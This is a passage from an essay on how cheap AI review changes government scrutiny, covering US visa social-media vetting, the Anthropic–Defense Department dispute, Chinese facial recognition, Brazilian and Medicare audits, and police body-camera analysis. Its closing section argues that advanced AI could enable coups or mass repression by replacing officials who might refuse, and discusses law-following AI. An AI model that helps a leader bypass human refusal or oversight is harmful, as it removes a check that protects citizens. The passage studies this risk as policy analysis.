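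The US government also gets evidence about many visa applicants by demanding it from them. Students were the first who had to open their social media profiles to officials. Bloomberg Government's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the department extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas in December 2025, and to groups including religious workers and fiancés of US citizens in March 2026. Since October 1, 2026, foreign journalists and professionals from Canada and Mexico have also had to make all their profiles public, under the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). The comment period for another proposal, which concerns people who visit without a visa, closed in February 2026, AIP notes.

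Spending ten minutes on each of 55 million people would take 9.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 4,400 officials. Software that read 50,000 tokens about each person would cost about $2 million at GPT-5.4-mini's price. The department hasn't published what its process costs or how much of it is automated, but press reports in 2025 described an AI-assisted program called "Catch and Revoke" that searched the accounts of student visa holders.

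By January 2026 the department had revoked over 100,000 visas for all reasons since President Trump took office, or about one for every 550 current holders. If software wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, screening every holder once would produce about 550,000 false flags. The revocation total doesn't show how many came from continuous vetting or how many were mistakes. Someone who loses a visa has little chance of getting a court to review the decision.

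Bloomberg Government also reports that the H-1B screening focused on people who had worked in misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. Every government vets foreigners, and most citizens would support checking visa holders for criminal records after they arrive. But checking their past work and their posts about it lets officials penalize lawful opinions. The software costs the same either way, so the harm it does depends almost entirely on the rule it applies.

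### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Continuous vetting applies to foreigners. In 2026, whether the US government might use AI to watch its own citizens became part of a dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

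Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Defense Department that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not anticipated it. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, and needed AI it could use for anything the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

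When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Two courts then reached different results under different laws.

On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court found no plausible reason to think the company would sabotage its own model, but accepted that the department may choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2-1. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear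 the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settled whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. Both sides say they oppose illegal mass surveillance, but they disagree about whether the law already forbids the things that AI makes cheap. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, stressed how much data the department and other agencies already collect. If the law mainly restricts collection, an agency could comply while using software to read everything already on file. On that point Amodei's worry seems well founded, because staff time used to limit how much of those files anyone read.

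The strongest argument for the department is that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a conservative think tank. Voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help with something the public wants.

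Anthropic had little control in practice. The district court found that the company's restrictions existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. One supplier's refusal doesn't stop the surveillance if another agrees, so stopping it would take a law or a refusal by every capable supplier.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

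Most of the evidence that automated surveillance helps a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost three million government purchases with news data on about 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

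It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought the most software also had the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. People protest more on fine days, so the researchers compared how much good weather increased protests in places that had already bought a lot of the software and in places that hadn't. The increase was smaller where the police had the software. The researchers also checked whether the result could be explained by richer areas buying more of everything.

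This evidence is indirect. Places that spend heavily on cameras may also censor more, which would keep some protests out of the news. It is still the best evidence that automated surveillance reduces dissent. The reduction may come as much from deterrence as from arrests, and Medicare's hospital audits also had a deterrent effect.

The research also found that the state's demand helped the industry. Firms produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a government contract. Related work by the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest.

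### Turning the checks on the powerful

In 2016 a group of Brazilian programmers raised about R$80,000 from the public to build Rosie, software that checks the expense claims of members of the Chamber of Deputies. Deputies can reclaim meals, fuel and travel, and the chamber publishes the claims. Rosie checked for meals that cost far more than usual, suppliers that had closed down, and claims made on the same day in cities too far apart for one person to visit. It posted suspicious claims on Twitter with a request for the public to look into them.

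In early 2017 the team sent the chamber more than 600 complaints about over 200 deputies. Some deputies repaid the money, including one who had claimed for 13 meals in one day. But the sums were small, few complaints led to repayment, and the project's organizers later turned to other work, such as making local government gazettes searchable.

American police forces have the opposite problem. They can discipline their officers but rarely know what the officers did, because body cameras produce far more video than supervisors can watch. In 2017, Rob Voigt and colleagues at Stanford had people rate how respectful a sample of officers' remarks were, trained a model on the ratings, and applied it to transcripts of body camera footage from 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after allowing for the officer's race,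 the severity of the offense, and the place and outcome of the stop.

Truleo sells software that transcribes body camera audio and marks insults, threats and good conduct. An officer who records three hours a day might generate 27,000 words, which GPT-5.4-mini could read for under three cents, not counting transcription. Paying a sergeant $50 an hour to listen to the recordings would cost $150. Seattle's police department stopped using Truleo after the officers' union objected that it was spying. The objection is serious, because careful officers would get false marks, just as call center agents would. But police forces also use plate readers and location data on members of the public, who have no union to object for them.

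Medicare's audits of private insurers involve much more money. The program pays Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, based on the diagnoses insurers report. An insurer is overpaid when it reports a diagnosis that is missing from the patient's medical record. CMS estimated in 2025 that these overpayments cost about $17 billion a year. It had last recovered a significant amount after auditing payments for 2007.

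In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all eligible plans every year, about 550 instead of 60. Software would flag unsupported diagnoses for medical coders to confirm, and the agency planned to increase its coders from 40 to about 2,000. It also wanted to apply the error rate in a sample to the insurer's whole contract, a method called extrapolation. If 200 records from a plan with 50,000 members showed an average overpayment of $150, CMS would recover $30,000 from the sample alone and $7.5 million with extrapolation.

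In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas threw out the 2023 rule behind this method, in a case brought by the insurer Humana. The judge found that CMS hadn't given the industry a proper chance to comment on its reasons for dropping an adjustment that would have reduced the amounts owed. The government appealed.

### Why scrutiny of the powerful stalls

| Reviewer | Has the records | Can impose a result | Outcome |
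|---|---|---|---|
| State Department, visa holders | Makes many applicants open their profiles | Yes | Over 100,000 visas revoked |
| Rosie, legislators | Yes, because the chamber publishes them | No | Few repayments |
| Seattle police managers, officers | Yes | Yes, but the union can resist | Department dropped the software |
| CMS, Medicare insurers | Has to request medical records | Yes, subject to the courts | Insurer won a lawsuit against the rule |

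Cost wasn't the obstacle in any of these cases. Rosie was cheap, machine reading of body-camera transcripts costs almost nothing, and CMS could have hired 2,000 coders for a small fraction of $17 billion. Access to records wasn't much of an obstacle either, except that CMS depends on insurers to supply the charts.

Brazil's federal government also audited local governments chosen by lottery. Auditors traveled to each town, so the checks were expensive and rare, but they worked for an agency that could refer cases to prosecutors. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against the town's officials more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of punishment other than losing an election. Rosie could check far more claims than those auditors but gave people little to fear beyond embarrassment.

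The reviewed parties in the last three rows of the table could also fight back. Insurers had lawyers, officers had a union, and deputies belonged to the body that decided what to do about the complaints. Hospitals got Medicare to pause its audits, and Fresno's residents got the city to stop fining them based on meter readings. Unemployed Australians needed four years to end a scheme that was unlawful from the start. The three advantages in the original argument leave out this ability to fight back. Cheap scrutiny tends to persist where the people it falls on can't organize, which is also a reason to expect more of it for benefit claimants, low-income taxpayers and foreigners than for insurers.

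This pattern comes from a few cases, which people studied or reported because something went wrong. A smoothly run audit of a powerful organization attracts less attention.

### What cheap judgment can do for people without power

Optimists also have evidence that people make arbitrary decisions when nobody checks them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City bail decisions to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In a simulation, following the model instead of the judges could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing crime. The model also reduced racial disparities. Nobody has shown that real judges given such a tool would achieve gains that large, but the gap between the model's simulated results and the judges' results is a fair measure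 of how inconsistent the judges' decisions were.

Cheap checks can also help people whose losses are too small to pursue. Before 2019, British phone and broadband customers received compensation in only about one case in seven when a repair was late or an engineer missed an appointment, according to the regulator Ofcom. Under a scheme Ofcom set up with the main providers, companies now detect these failures in their own records and pay without waiting for a complaint, so the customer doesn't need the records, the rule or the power to act. An insurer could likewise recheck its own refusals and pay the wrong ones, and patients wouldn't need software to write appeals. But insurers have little reason to volunteer for this, and the broadband companies agreed under pressure from a regulator.

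Publishing official records lets citizens search them when an agency won't. Rosie's organizers found questionable claims that the chamber had paid. If a prosecutor or an audit court had to answer such complaints within a fixed time, the same software would become a serious check on legislators, and the arrangement would cost little compared with their salaries.

These gains depend on someone with authority allowing them. The State Department could extend vetting to new visa classes by posting an announcement. CMS had to make a formal rule before applying its new method to insurers, and it lost in court because it had made the rule badly. Procedure slows scrutiny of well-defended parties more than scrutiny of others, so cheaper review will probably widen that gap until lawmakers deliberately direct some of the review at well-defended parties.

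### If software can also act

What follows is argument about systems more capable than those in use, and there is little evidence to test it.

The first change would be in what a reviewer can check. Most of the systems that recovered money or stopped payments compared tidy records such as wages, flight bookings or bank balances. More capable models could review conversations, video and years of correspondence, where the evidence is scattered and its meaning depends on context. People speak very roughly 16,000 words a day. At GPT-5.4-mini's price, reading everything said by 16 million people, about the population of East Germany, would cost around $260,000 a day, or $96 million a year. Recording and transcription would add far more to the cost. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, had about 90,000 employees and many more informants, but still heard only a small part of what people said.

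Reading alone wouldn't give a government control. If software flagged one person in a thousand each day, the security service would have 16,000 new cases daily, more than a staff of 90,000 could investigate for long.

Software that could carry out the follow-up would remove that limit. It could write to or telephone people, question them, weigh their answers, freeze their accounts and rule on their appeals. This could be a great improvement for ordinary agencies. HMRC's child benefit scheme, for example, would not have suffered from a lack of experienced staff. But people would also lose the protection that staff shortages gave them against agencies that were wrong or malicious.

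The most serious worry is that automation could remove a restraint on large-scale repression, which has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces that had prepared to stop them held back. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal software no longer needs their consent. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

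Automated scrutiny still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, because somebody has to build the models, run the data centers and maintain the cameras. But there are far fewer of them than the Stasi had employees, and a government can replace or compel them more easily. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

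Another possibility, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse illegal orders, as a human official should. This would help against a leader who breaks the law, but not if the leader can rewrite it. Someone outside the government would also have to confirm that the deployed model still refuses, and Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used the model it supplied.
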